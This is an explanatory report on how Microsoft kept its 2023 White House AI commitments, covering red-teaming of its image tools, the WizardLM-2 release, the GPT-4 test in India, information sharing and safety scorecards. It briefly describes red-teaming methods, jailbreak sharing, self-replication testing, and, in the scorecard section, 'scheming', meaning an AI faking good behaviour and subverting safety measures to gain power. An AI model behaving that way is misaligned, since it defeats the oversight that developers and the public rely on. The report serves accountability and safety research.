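# Microsoft's account of how it kept the White House AI commitments, July 2023 to July 2024

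## What did Microsoft promise, what did it report a year later, and who has checked?

The White House AI commitments are eight voluntary promises about the safe development of artificial intelligence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them to the Biden administration on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues. No law enforces the promises, and the White House set up no way to monitor them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the lack of monitoring a key flaw in their design.

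A year after the signing, the reporter Melissa Heikkilä (2024) asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Her article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, ran in MIT Technology Review on 22 July 2024. Microsoft's answer (the "July 2024 account") covers testing, information sharing, security, the labelling of AI-made content and research on harms to society.

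That account raises three separate questions: whether Microsoft did what it said, whether what it did met the commitment, and whether the commitment caused it. A company can truthfully report work that falls short of its promise, and it can also keep a promise without changing what it was already doing. Microsoft may have done the second. *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, the blog post that announced its signature, describes a responsible-AI programme that the company had already been building for seven years.

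### The eight commitments and their scope

The full text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Cut to a line each, the companies promised to:

1. red-team their models or systems, which means deliberately attacking or misusing them to find flaws, with both their own staff (internal) and outside experts (external);
2. work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
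3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders (whoever copies the weights has the model);
4. give outsiders a reason to find and report flaws, for instance through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for such reports;
5. help people tell whether audio or visual content is AI-made, through provenance metadata (signed information attached to a file about its origin), a watermark (a signal placed in the content itself), or both;
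6. report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and which uses suit them;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy;
8. develop and deploy frontier AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the commitments use weak verbs, such as "work toward" sharing information, which a company can do for a long time without sharing much. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research centre GovAI, points out that the commitments require red-teaming but do not specify how the results should affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts must see the version about to be released.

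Where the commitments mention particular models, a scope clause limits them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Five of the eight commitments contain the words "in scope" or "within scope". These cover red-teaming, model weights, outside reporting of flaws, content labelling and public reporting. The words don't appear in the three on information sharing, societal-risk research and society's great challenges.

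The promise is especially hard to apply to Microsoft, which mostly deployed OpenAI's models in the year under review. The language models it trained itself, the Phi family, were small by design and were not meant to surpass GPT-4, which set the threshold. So on a strict reading, Microsoft could have released every Phi model without outside testing and still kept the promise, because it had trained no model that the promise covered. On a looser reading, the promise could also apply to the many systems Microsoft builds on OpenAI's models, because the first commitment covers "models or systems". But the White House text doesn't specify which of the two companies would then be responsible for the testing.

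When the second group of companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the clause. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments now covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one. A new Phi model could well qualify under that wording. It is unclear whether the new wording also bound the July signatories, and any verdict on Microsoft depends largely on the answer.

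### Microsoft's fourteen further pledges

Microsoft endorsed all eight White House commitments and added its own. *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation* (Microsoft, 2023) contains 14 numbered pledges, several of which restate White House commitments in more detail. The paper is dated 19 July, two days before the White House event.

Eight of the 14 commitments concern Microsoft's own conduct. Microsoft promised to red-team its AI systems before release, deploy provenance tools, implement the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, follow safety practices for high-risk systems, manage cybersecurity risks, tell people when they are dealing with an AI, give academic researchers more access to models, and publish an annual transparency report. Three more depend on partners: a forum of leading developers to work on evaluation standards, an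 exchange of information about security threats, and a pilot with the National Science Foundation for a shared national research resource.

The paper is more useful than the White House text on the OpenAI problem because it separates Microsoft's duties for OpenAI's models from those for its own. For OpenAI models sold through its Azure cloud, Microsoft said it would refer customers to OpenAI's own red-teaming results and rely on OpenAI's documentation. For "new and highly capable foundation models" that it might train itself, Microsoft would arrange testing by independent outside experts before release, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and share summaries with "key stakeholders". High-risk applications would be tested by people independent of the product team, though not necessarily of Microsoft, regardless of who made the underlying model. The paper does not define "highly capable",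 so whether Phi falls under the outside-testing pledge is again open to argument.

The remaining three pledges are promises to support regulation, and they go well beyond anything in the White House text:

- **Licensing.** Microsoft would back a licensing regime, run by a new regulator, for highly capable models. Developers above a threshold of capability or computing power would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks and test extensively before release. The data centres that run such models would need licences as well.
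- **Know-your-customer checks.** Microsoft would back a version of the rule that makes banks verify who their clients are. AI developers would have to know the cloud on which their models run, and in sensitive cases someone in the chain would have to know the customers using them.
- **A national registry.** Microsoft would back a public, government-run website that lists high-risk AI systems in use, on the pattern of Amsterdam's register of algorithms.

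None of the three pledges appears in Heikkilä's article, but she organised her questions around the eight White House commitments, which don't include them, so their absence is not evidence that Microsoft dropped them. There is some slight evidence of follow-through on licensing. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records that Microsoft still supported a coordinated global licensing regime in October 2023. The pledge of an annual report is the easiest of the 14 to check, and Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) shows that the company was still publishing one two years later.

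### How the July 2024 account came about

Of the seven companies, only Inflection did not answer Heikkilä. Two outside experts reviewed the replies: Rishi Bommasani, who studies large AI models at Stanford University, and Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan who works on AI and democracy.

Heikkilä then gave a verdict on each of the eight commitments. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the companies did best on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, and on investment in safety research. She found less evidence of progress on sharing information, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. Hickok's overall judgment was that the companies showed some good practices towards their own products but were "nowhere near" where they should be on governance and the protection of rights, which Hindi (2024) repeats in *Hickok* on the University of Michigan's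 site.

These verdicts are all about the industry as a whole, so neither a favourable verdict on red-teaming nor an unfavourable one on information sharing shows how Microsoft itself performed. Microsoft could have done less red-teaming than Anthropic or OpenAI, for example.

Microsoft does not appear to have published its full reply. Wang and colleagues gathered signatories' statements about their own conduct under the commitments, and for Microsoft they cite a document from 2023, not an answer from 2024. They also describe the replies to journalists as brief. Outsiders can therefore test only Heikkilä's summary, and a claim that looks vague there may have been more exact in the full reply.

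In the same article Brandie Nonnecke, a technology-policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the companies are in effect setting the standards by which others judge them. Microsoft's own blog post lends this some support, as it thanked the President for bringing the industry together to "hammer out concrete steps". The companies also chose which of their activities to report, so their replies will tend to list what went well, even if every item is true.

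A second one-year check appeared at about the same time. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, reviewed the companies' record for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* and concluded that most were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. He criticized Microsoft for gaps in its testing and for what its bug bounty left out. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital-rights group, added that companies say they red-team, but outsiders do not know what they test for or what they find, which makes every check of this kind harder.

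### The commitments rubric

Wang and colleagues have come closest to an audit of the promises themselves. They divided the White House text into 30 indicators, each a phrase quoted from the commitments and turned into a yes-or-no question. For example, the sentence about empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children became four indicators. To meet the one on "empowering" a team, the company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

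Wang and colleagues then collected each of the 16 signatories' own documents, published up to 31 December 2024, and left out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. An automated search helped to find more. Two of the four independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). All four settled the rest by discussion. They call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. About half of the final answers are yes, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. They blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

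Microsoft meets 22 of the 30 indicators (73.3%), which puts it fourth behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80%) and Google (76.7%). The average is 53%. Microsoft is only one indicator behind Google and two ahead of Amazon and Meta.

| Commitment | Microsoft | Microsoft, % | Average of 16 companies, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 1 of 3 | 33 | 35 |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | 75 | 53 |
| Model weight security | 2 of 3 | 67 | 23 |
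| Third-party reporting | 2 of 2 | 100 | 34 |
| Provenance and watermarking | 4 of 4 | 100 | 92 |
| Societal-risk research | 3 of 4 | 75 | 55 |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 71 | 64 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 67 | 35 |

The top six rows are the areas that the July 2024 account covers. There Microsoft meets 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 15 of 20 indicators, or 75%, almost the same as its overall score. Red-teaming is the odd one out, and the only commitment on which Microsoft falls below the average. (The paper's abstract gives the average for weight security as 17%, not 23%. The gap comes from one company, Palantir, which scores zero in one version of the results and full marks in the other. Microsoft's score is the same in both.)

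A point on this rubric means that the search found a company document sufficient to show that the company had satisfied that part of the promise, and a zero means that it found none. The score therefore measures disclosure. Only the sixth commitment requires publication, and Wang and colleagues say that a company might keep the others privately and score zero on them. Scores can also overstate compliance, because they gave credit for constructive steps even where the same company did something contradictory elsewhere. They used no third-party sources, so an embarrassing incident could lower a company's score only if the company itself had written about it.

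Six of Microsoft's 15 points in the areas above depend on the company's own word, because the only source cited for them is a Microsoft document from 2023. That document shows what Microsoft said its policies were in the year it signed the commitments, but it cannot show what the company did between then and July 2024.

Wang and colleagues judged model-specific indicators on each company's flagship model, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model released in December 2024. That choice makes sense under the September 2023 scope, but Phi-4 probably falls outside the July 2023 scope, which is the one Microsoft signed. If so, a zero for not reporting a test of Phi-4 would not be a breach. Other points come from work with OpenAI's models, including part of the provenance credit, which is for a tool that checks images made with OpenAI's DALL-E through Azure.

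The rubric gives little evidence of whether the promises changed anything. The automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the July signing, so earlier work could earn points. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' practices simply fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after signing, partly to show whether they changed their behaviour.

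The rubric is also not wholly separate from the magazine's exercise. Bommasani, who reviewed the replies for Heikkilä, is one of the four people who developed the rubric, and they thank Heikkilä in the paper for discussions. The two checks use different evidence and largely agree, but their agreement is somewhat weaker confirmation than it would be if the people involved had no connection.

### A score of 3%

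Stein-Perlman also runs a scorecard, AI Lab Watch, whose scores differ greatly from the rubric's. As of 13 July 2025, Microsoft scored 3% overall. It got 0% each for sharing information on risks, preventing catastrophic misuse, and preparing for extreme security threats; 1% each for planning and assessing risks; 2% for preventing "scheming" (an AI faking good behaviour and subverting safety measures to gain power); and 15% for boosting safety research. After weighting, safety research accounts for about 2.1 of Microsoft's 2.9 points.

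Stein-Perlman's scorecard is motivated by the worry that future AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He lists actions that would make one less likely, looks for public information on whether each company takes them, and weights the criteria by how much they matter for safety and how much they reveal. He calls the weights and scores largely judgment calls. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced this version, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information, though in the comments he defended the numbers as much better than nothing. He seems to have had little contact with Microsoft. In *Questions for labs*, he says he sent questions to several developers but failed to reach Microsoft.

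Microsoft's scores of 73% on the rubric and 3% on AI Lab Watch can both be right, because the two tests measure different things. The rubric measures whether a company has documented some step that fits the wording of a commitment. AI Lab Watch measures how far a company has got towards what its author thinks catastrophic risk demands, and even the leader, Anthropic, scored only 27%. On information sharing, Microsoft scored 75% on the rubric for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that it co-founded in July 2023. The second commitment requires little more than joining a forum. Microsoft scored 0% for information sharing on AI Lab Watch, which looks for information about incidents, risks and capabilities that the company has actually shared.

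The same applies to planning, since no White House commitment required a plan for the sudden arrival of dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's score of 1% there may be a serious criticism, but it is not a finding that the company broke its word. AI Lab Watch keeps its page on companies' commitments separate from the scorecard. Even Stein-Perlman, by far the harsher of the two graders, told Transformer that most companies were technically keeping most of their promises.

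### Scorecards in 2026

The best-known current scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, leaves Microsoft out. It grades nine companies, which the institute picked mainly for having the most capable models on a public leaderboard in April 2026. This repeats the scope problem of 2023, because a test designed for companies that build frontier models misses a company that mostly deploys someone else's. Even if the index covered Microsoft, it would not show whether Microsoft kept its White House commitments, because it tracks later voluntary schemes, such as the safety commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

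Microsoft is more likely to appear in the ranking by SaferAI, a non-profit that updated its ratings in July 2026. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to score the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, also lists 12 companies with such frameworks, including Microsoft, so SaferAI very probably scored Microsoft's. However, SaferAI grades the quality of the written framework, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) traces its origin to the Seoul commitments. Its score would therefore be little evidence of whether the company kept the promises it had made in Washington ten months before Seoul.

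## Did Microsoft test its AI systems properly before release?

Microsoft told Heikkilä that both its own staff and outsiders red-team its systems. It named one outside tester, NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard had evaluated the risk of deepfakes (realistic fake images) in Microsoft's text-to-image tool.

### NewsGuard's test of Designer

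The test did take place. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), published two months before the July 2024 account, describes it in a short case study. NewsGuard prompted Designer, Microsoft's image generator, to make pictures that supported well-known false stories about politics, international affairs and elections. Of the 275 images, 12% (about 33) had problematic content. Microsoft then improved its prompt blocking, content filters and the standing instructions that steer the tool. It re-entered the prompts that had produced problematic images and reported that 3.6% of the new output was problematic.

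The 3.6% is probably a share of the 275 images, since ten out of 275 comes to 3.6% and no whole number out of 33 does. That would mean Microsoft counted every prompt that had passed the first time as passing again, and that about 10 of the 33 failed prompts still failed after the fixes. The true figure could be higher, because image generators give different results for the same prompt and Microsoft describes no second attempt at the prompts that had passed. Microsoft (2023) itself said in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, its paper for the UK AI Safety Summit, that a prompt that causes no failure once may cause one the next time, so red-teamers need several attempts. Microsoft also ran the retest itself, on prompts it already knew when it made the fixes.

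In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group with no stake in the product, published a test of four image generators, including Microsoft's Image Creator. It ran 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election through them and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. That is an average for the four tools, so Microsoft's own rate could be well above or below it. *T2I Content Moderation 2024*, an academic study of text-to-image tools, points out that red-team prompts may not reflect how people actually use the tools. Neither 12% nor 41% is therefore an estimate of how often ordinary users get such pictures.

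NewsGuard would probably describe its work as red-teaming, since it called its August 2024 test of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company X, a "red team analysis". That test used 20 prompts based on false claims that NewsGuard had catalogued. This is narrower than an open-ended attack, in which testers change their approach as they learn what works, but it is still a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave.

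Microsoft's claim was true, and NewsGuard's test also changed the product, which is more than the commitment required. But the test is weak evidence that Microsoft kept its commitment to draw on independent experts for "all major public releases of new models within scope". NewsGuard tested an application, Designer, for one kind of harm, and Designer used an OpenAI model, DALL-E 3. The test probably came after release, because Designer was already in use by the end of 2023, when Microsoft was attaching provenance metadata to its images.

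### One point out of three

The White House text lists five areas to which red-teaming must give significant attention:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws;
- the effects of tool use and of interaction with other systems, including control of physical equipment;
- the capacity of models to copy themselves ("self-replicate");
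- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

NewsGuard's test covered only societal risk. The more relevant promise for dangerous capabilities is Microsoft's own pledge to have outsiders test any "new and highly capable" model it trained. In its paper for the UK summit in autumn 2023, Microsoft wrote that it was "building out" the capacity for such tests, which would cover biosecurity and cybersecurity. In May 2024 it wrote that it was still "building external red teaming capacity". Microsoft doesn't report a finished test of this kind in either document's discussion of the pledge. None may have been due if Microsoft considered no Phi model highly capable.

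On the commitments rubric, Wang and colleagues credited Microsoft with internal red-teaming because its AI Red Team looks for safety and security flaws in its latest models. They withheld the point for external red-teaming because Microsoft had reported building the capacity without making clear whether outsiders had tested its models. Nvidia earned that point by taking part in only one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

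The zero for coverage of risks rests on weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues based it on PyRIT, Microsoft's free red-teaming tool, which they found covers many risks but not autonomy or self-replication. The risks PyRIT covers needn't match those that Microsoft's own staff test for. Stein-Perlman had reached a similar conclusion by July 2024, when he told Transformer that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could self-replicate. Meta replied that it tests for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. Transformer printed no reply from Microsoft. Neither finding rules out the possibility that Microsoft ran such tests without disclosing them.

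Self-replication may not be the only gap. Wang and colleagues note that the published safety evaluations of Phi-4 also leave out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In Microsoft's defence, a small model like Phi-4 was unlikely to copy itself. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's red-teaming of o1, one of its much stronger models, covered the whole White House list.

The rubric's scores for the seven companies that Heikkilä asked show how her "Good" for the industry's red-teaming can go with a poor result for Microsoft:

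| Company | Internal red-teaming | External red-teaming | Coverage of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the seven companies score 12 of 21 points (57%), or 12 of 18 (67%) without Inflection, which didn't reply. Anthropic and OpenAI earn half of the 12 points. Microsoft and Amazon score lowest of the six companies that replied.

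### The AI Red Team and PyRIT

Microsoft has a stronger case on internal testing. It set up its AI Red Team in 2018 and calls it the first in the industry. The team attacks both models on their own and finished applications, since an application's safeguards can fail even when the model behaves well. It also looks for harm that arises in ordinary use, such as stereotyped output. Microsoft planned to keep its pledge of independent testing for high-risk products through this team.

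Microsoft's most detailed example is the launch of Bing Chat, the chatbot it added to its search engine in early 2023. Microsoft says it red-teamed the underlying model extensively with OpenAI, then put the application through many rounds of red-teaming before a limited preview. Other testers used the chatbot as ordinary people would, to find problems that can arise without an attacker. After release, testers from different regions and backgrounds kept trying to break it, and their findings went into the data Microsoft uses to improve the system.

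PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) automates part of red-teaming. A tester supplies opening prompts, and the tool generates more of them, adapts its next attempt to the system's answers, and scores the answers with content filters. Microsoft released it in February 2024. According to Microsoft, developers had made more than 200 copies for their own use by May. By then Microsoft had also published guidance and a case study on red-teaming applications built on language models.

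None of this shows that the commitments changed much, because the AI Red Team was already five years old when Microsoft signed them. They could have made a difference to outside testing, since Microsoft explicitly linked its plans for external red-teaming to the July 2023 commitments. But outside testing also has the least evidence of completed work by July 2024.

### WizardLM-2

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a language model that anyone could download, and deleted it a few hours later. They had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test, which checks whether a model produces abusive or hateful text. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, so Microsoft could no longer withdraw it. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

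The case shows that Microsoft required a test but that a team could release a model without it. Someone noticed quickly, which counts in Microsoft's favour. Microsoft usually limits the damage from a mistake by releasing a product to a few users first and widening access in phases, but that doesn't work for a model that people can copy. Microsoft could improve Designer's filters after NewsGuard's test because the tool ran on its own servers.

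The release of WizardLM-2 probably did not breach the White House commitment. The commitment's scope clause covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, and the researchers claimed only that WizardLM-2 was one of the most powerful open models. 404 Media's report also gives no sign that the model was unusually toxic. But the release did break Microsoft's own rule that teams must assess and manage the risks of generative AI before deployment, which the company repeated in its transparency report weeks later.

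### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft has a further check for the most powerful models, a Deployment Safety Board run jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021. The two companies agree on capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs a review before its first release or before it goes into a product. Staff prepare a detailed record of how they found, measured and reduced the risks, including adversarial tests and outside evaluations "as appropriate". Microsoft then runs a separate safety review of the product.

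In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told the New York Times that Microsoft had bypassed the board. His account, in a report that the NZ Herald reprinted, is that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Kokotajlo said he was told that the board hadn't approved the test. The board learned of it through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model at all, and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. (It's hard to square a predecessor in 2023 with a board whose processes date from 2021, unless the body had simply changed its name.)

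Kokotajlo's evidence was second-hand, but others have since supported it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, The Batch newsletter's summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, lists the unapproved test in India among the things OpenAI's chief executive failed to tell his board. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the same sequence of events when testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model was not a huge risk, but reliable safety processes would matter more as the technology became more powerful.

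The Indian news outlet Madhyamam reports in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* that Microsoft has reversed its denial and confirmed that it tested GPT-4 in Bing in India. Madhyamam also says The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway.

This test took place before the White House commitments existed, so Microsoft can't have broken them with it. But the test does make the board's existence weaker evidence of careful testing. In its paper for the UK summit, Microsoft named GPT-4 as a model that had gone through the joint review. That may well be true, but the review came after Indian users already had the model.

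The denial also affects how far the July 2024 account can be trusted, because much of what Microsoft has reported about its testing likewise rests only on the company's word. Shaw may have been misinformed rather than trying to mislead, but Microsoft was wrong about its own test of its partner's most important model, and outsiders learned of the test from former OpenAI employees and journalists.

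### Copilot Designer

In March 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, published a letter to the company's board about another Microsoft image generator, Copilot Designer, and the OpenAI model behind it, DALL-E 3. He complained that DALL-E 3 tended to "unintentionally" include images that sexually objectify women, according to an AFP story carried by the Taipei Times (2024).

One employee's letter can't establish how often this happened, and it doesn't show that Microsoft skipped a test. But if Jones was right, people could get harmful pictures without trying to, and a red team that only imitates attackers would miss many of them. The problem also falls under societal risks, which are on the White House list.

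NewsGuard's test wouldn't have caught it, since NewsGuard asked for false political stories. The test also didn't cover sexual deepfakes of real people, although unknown users had reportedly made explicit images of Taylor Swift with Designer, according to Neowin's *Microsoft releases its first annual AI transparency report*. So the outside test that Microsoft chose to cite left out the kinds of harm that were drawing the most criticism of its image tools.

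### Testing since 2024

Microsoft's internal testing has grown. DIGIT reports that the company's AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024, covering the Copilot products, every major model added to the Azure OpenAI Service and each new Phi release. If Microsoft did test every Phi release, Phi-4 had an internal test before the rubric's cut-off date. WizardLM-2 came from a research group and was not part of any of those product lines, which may help to explain why it missed testing. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that the company extended its tools for measuring and reducing risk from text to images, audio and video.

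In 2023 Microsoft pledged that outside experts would test particular models before release. The clearest sign of that outside capacity came much later, when Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) announced an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents. The alliance's stated purpose is to expand research and understanding of priority risks, which university researchers could do without ever seeing an unreleased model. The alliance could provide experts for pre-release tests, but creating it doesn't by itself fulfil the pledge.

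The pledge matters more now that Microsoft trains more of its own models, including the text-to-image models MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. The online version of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* uses them as a case study in layered safeguards. Microsoft has also rewritten its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for its product teams. The Standard has separate chapters on the duties of those who develop a model and those who deploy it, and Microsoft has both sets of duties for its own models.

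The criticism about self-replication doesn't necessarily apply to these newer models, because it rests on evidence from 2024 or earlier. Testing an image generator for self-replication would make little sense anyway. The test matters for language models that can write code and operate other software, and Microsoft's pledge of outside testing would also matter most for those models.

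## Did Microsoft share safety information and protect its models?

On information sharing, the July 2024 account mostly lists bodies that Microsoft had joined. Microsoft had co-founded the Frontier Model Forum, belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, and had a seat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. It had also contributed to guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with researchers and campaign groups.

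### Membership and actual sharing

These claims are true, but most are weak evidence that Microsoft passed any information on. The UN body, on which Microsoft's responsible-AI chief Natasha Crampton sat, advised on how countries should govern AI together. The Partnership's guidance, published for comment in October 2023, gives general advice on releasing large models safely. Neither was a channel for reporting a dangerous flaw in a particular model. The consortium is closer to what Microsoft promised because a government agency set it up. But all 16 signatories belong to it, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies use it to give the government non-public information.

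The Frontier Model Forum matters more. Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House event. In its pledges, dated a week before the launch, Microsoft had named the same three partners and promised to work with the White House on a "focused forum" for evaluation standards. The Forum therefore probably came out of the same negotiations as the commitments, and it is fairly plausible that the commitments led to it.

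Bommasani, who reviewed the replies for Heikkilä, doubted that working through a non-profit funded by the companies was in the spirit of the commitments. He also gave the best argument for it, which is that the Forum could let competitors share safety information they normally can't. Even if they told the public nothing, they might work out together how to reduce the risks.

Microsoft earns three of the rubric's four points, all through forum membership. One is for belonging to any forum, and every signatory earns it. The other two are for sharing information with companies and for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Microsoft earns both because it is in the Frontier Model Forum.

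Those two points look generous. Wang and colleagues required companies to share information beyond what they publish, and their evidence stops at the end of 2024. On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced its members' first agreement to exchange such information. The Forum explained in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that it had spent the past year deciding what members would share and arranging legal protections. During that time it had also tried out briefings based on members' publications, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that Anthropic had published.

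So when Microsoft answered Heikkilä, the Forum was still building its main channel for sharing. Microsoft had helped with the Forum's published case studies on red-teaming. It was also working with the other members on a process for disclosing dangerous capabilities, as it told the UK government in autumn 2023. The commitment was only to "work toward" sharing, which Microsoft was doing.

Bommasani's more hopeful view has held up fairly well since then. The 2025 agreement covers flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity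 prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

Microsoft was still one of the six members in June 2026, when the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, named them in testimony to a congressional subcommittee. Meserole (2026) also cited the exchange as an achievement. But the Forum reports only what its members have shared collectively, so a company could receive every warning without sending any. Some of this secrecy is justified because a published jailbreak helps attackers, but it leaves Microsoft's own contribution unknown.

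The exchange also doesn't fulfil Microsoft's separate pledge to take part in a "multistakeholder" exchange of information about threats. Microsoft described that pledge as timely exchange between the private and public sectors, but the Forum's agreement at first covered only its members. The Forum has since said it plans to try sharing with other AI companies and to build channels to governments "as needed".

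### Testing agreements with governments

Microsoft did not earn the rubric's fourth point, which is for sharing information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, because they agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for risk assessments. Wang and colleagues did not count Microsoft's sales of AI services to federal agencies, because the company doesn't disclose what it tells the agencies about its models.

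It isn't fair to criticize the July 2024 account for the missing point, however, because Microsoft fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic only later. The agreements with those two companies were announced in August 2024, a month after Heikkilä's article, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology.

On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced new agreements with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it isn't refusing. Wang and colleagues would probably give Microsoft the fourth point for this agreement.

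Microsoft also announced an agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The work with the institute covers high-risk capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations. With CAISI, Microsoft plans to develop shared datasets and methods for adversarial testing and to have its own frontier models tested.

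The agreement doesn't show that any of Microsoft's models have been tested. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by the day of the announcement, but it didn't say how many, if any, were of Microsoft's models. It is also hard to credit the 2023 commitments with an agreement that came almost three years later. NIST links the terms to the priorities of the current commerce secretary and to America's AI Action Plan, both of which belong to the administration after Biden's.

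Outside such agreements, governments still depend largely on what companies volunteer. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), in a brief on information sharing, described how a developer might tell an agency, perhaps informally, about a new capability or early red-teaming results. It called for clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage such sharing.

### Public reporting

Microsoft's annual Responsible AI Transparency Report fulfils one of the company's own pledges, to explain how it governs AI and give case studies. It is not Microsoft's answer to the sixth White House commitment, which is about reports on particular models.

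Microsoft published the first report in May 2024, ten months after the pledge. It describes how product teams identify, measure and reduce the risks of generative AI, how Microsoft decides whether to release a product, and what help it gives customers. In this case the timing suggests that the promise changed what Microsoft did, since it had not published such a report before. But Microsoft itself had added this promise to the White House's list.

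The second report, published in 2025, covers the previous year. Microsoft says in the summary that it introduced an internal tool that gathers the paperwork for its pre-release reviews in one place.

The third reports that Microsoft supported more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", its category for high-impact or higher-risk applications, from July 2025 to June 2026. Over 30% of them involved AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. These figures don't show how often a review stopped a release or forced a change, which would be a better test of whether the reviews work.

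Microsoft scores five of the rubric's seven points for reports on particular models, all based on the documents for Phi-4, which describe the model's capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and red-teaming results. Some of these points are easy to earn, since all 16 companies report capabilities and all but Apple list inappropriate uses. Microsoft ties with OpenAI and Meta, behind Anthropic, Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

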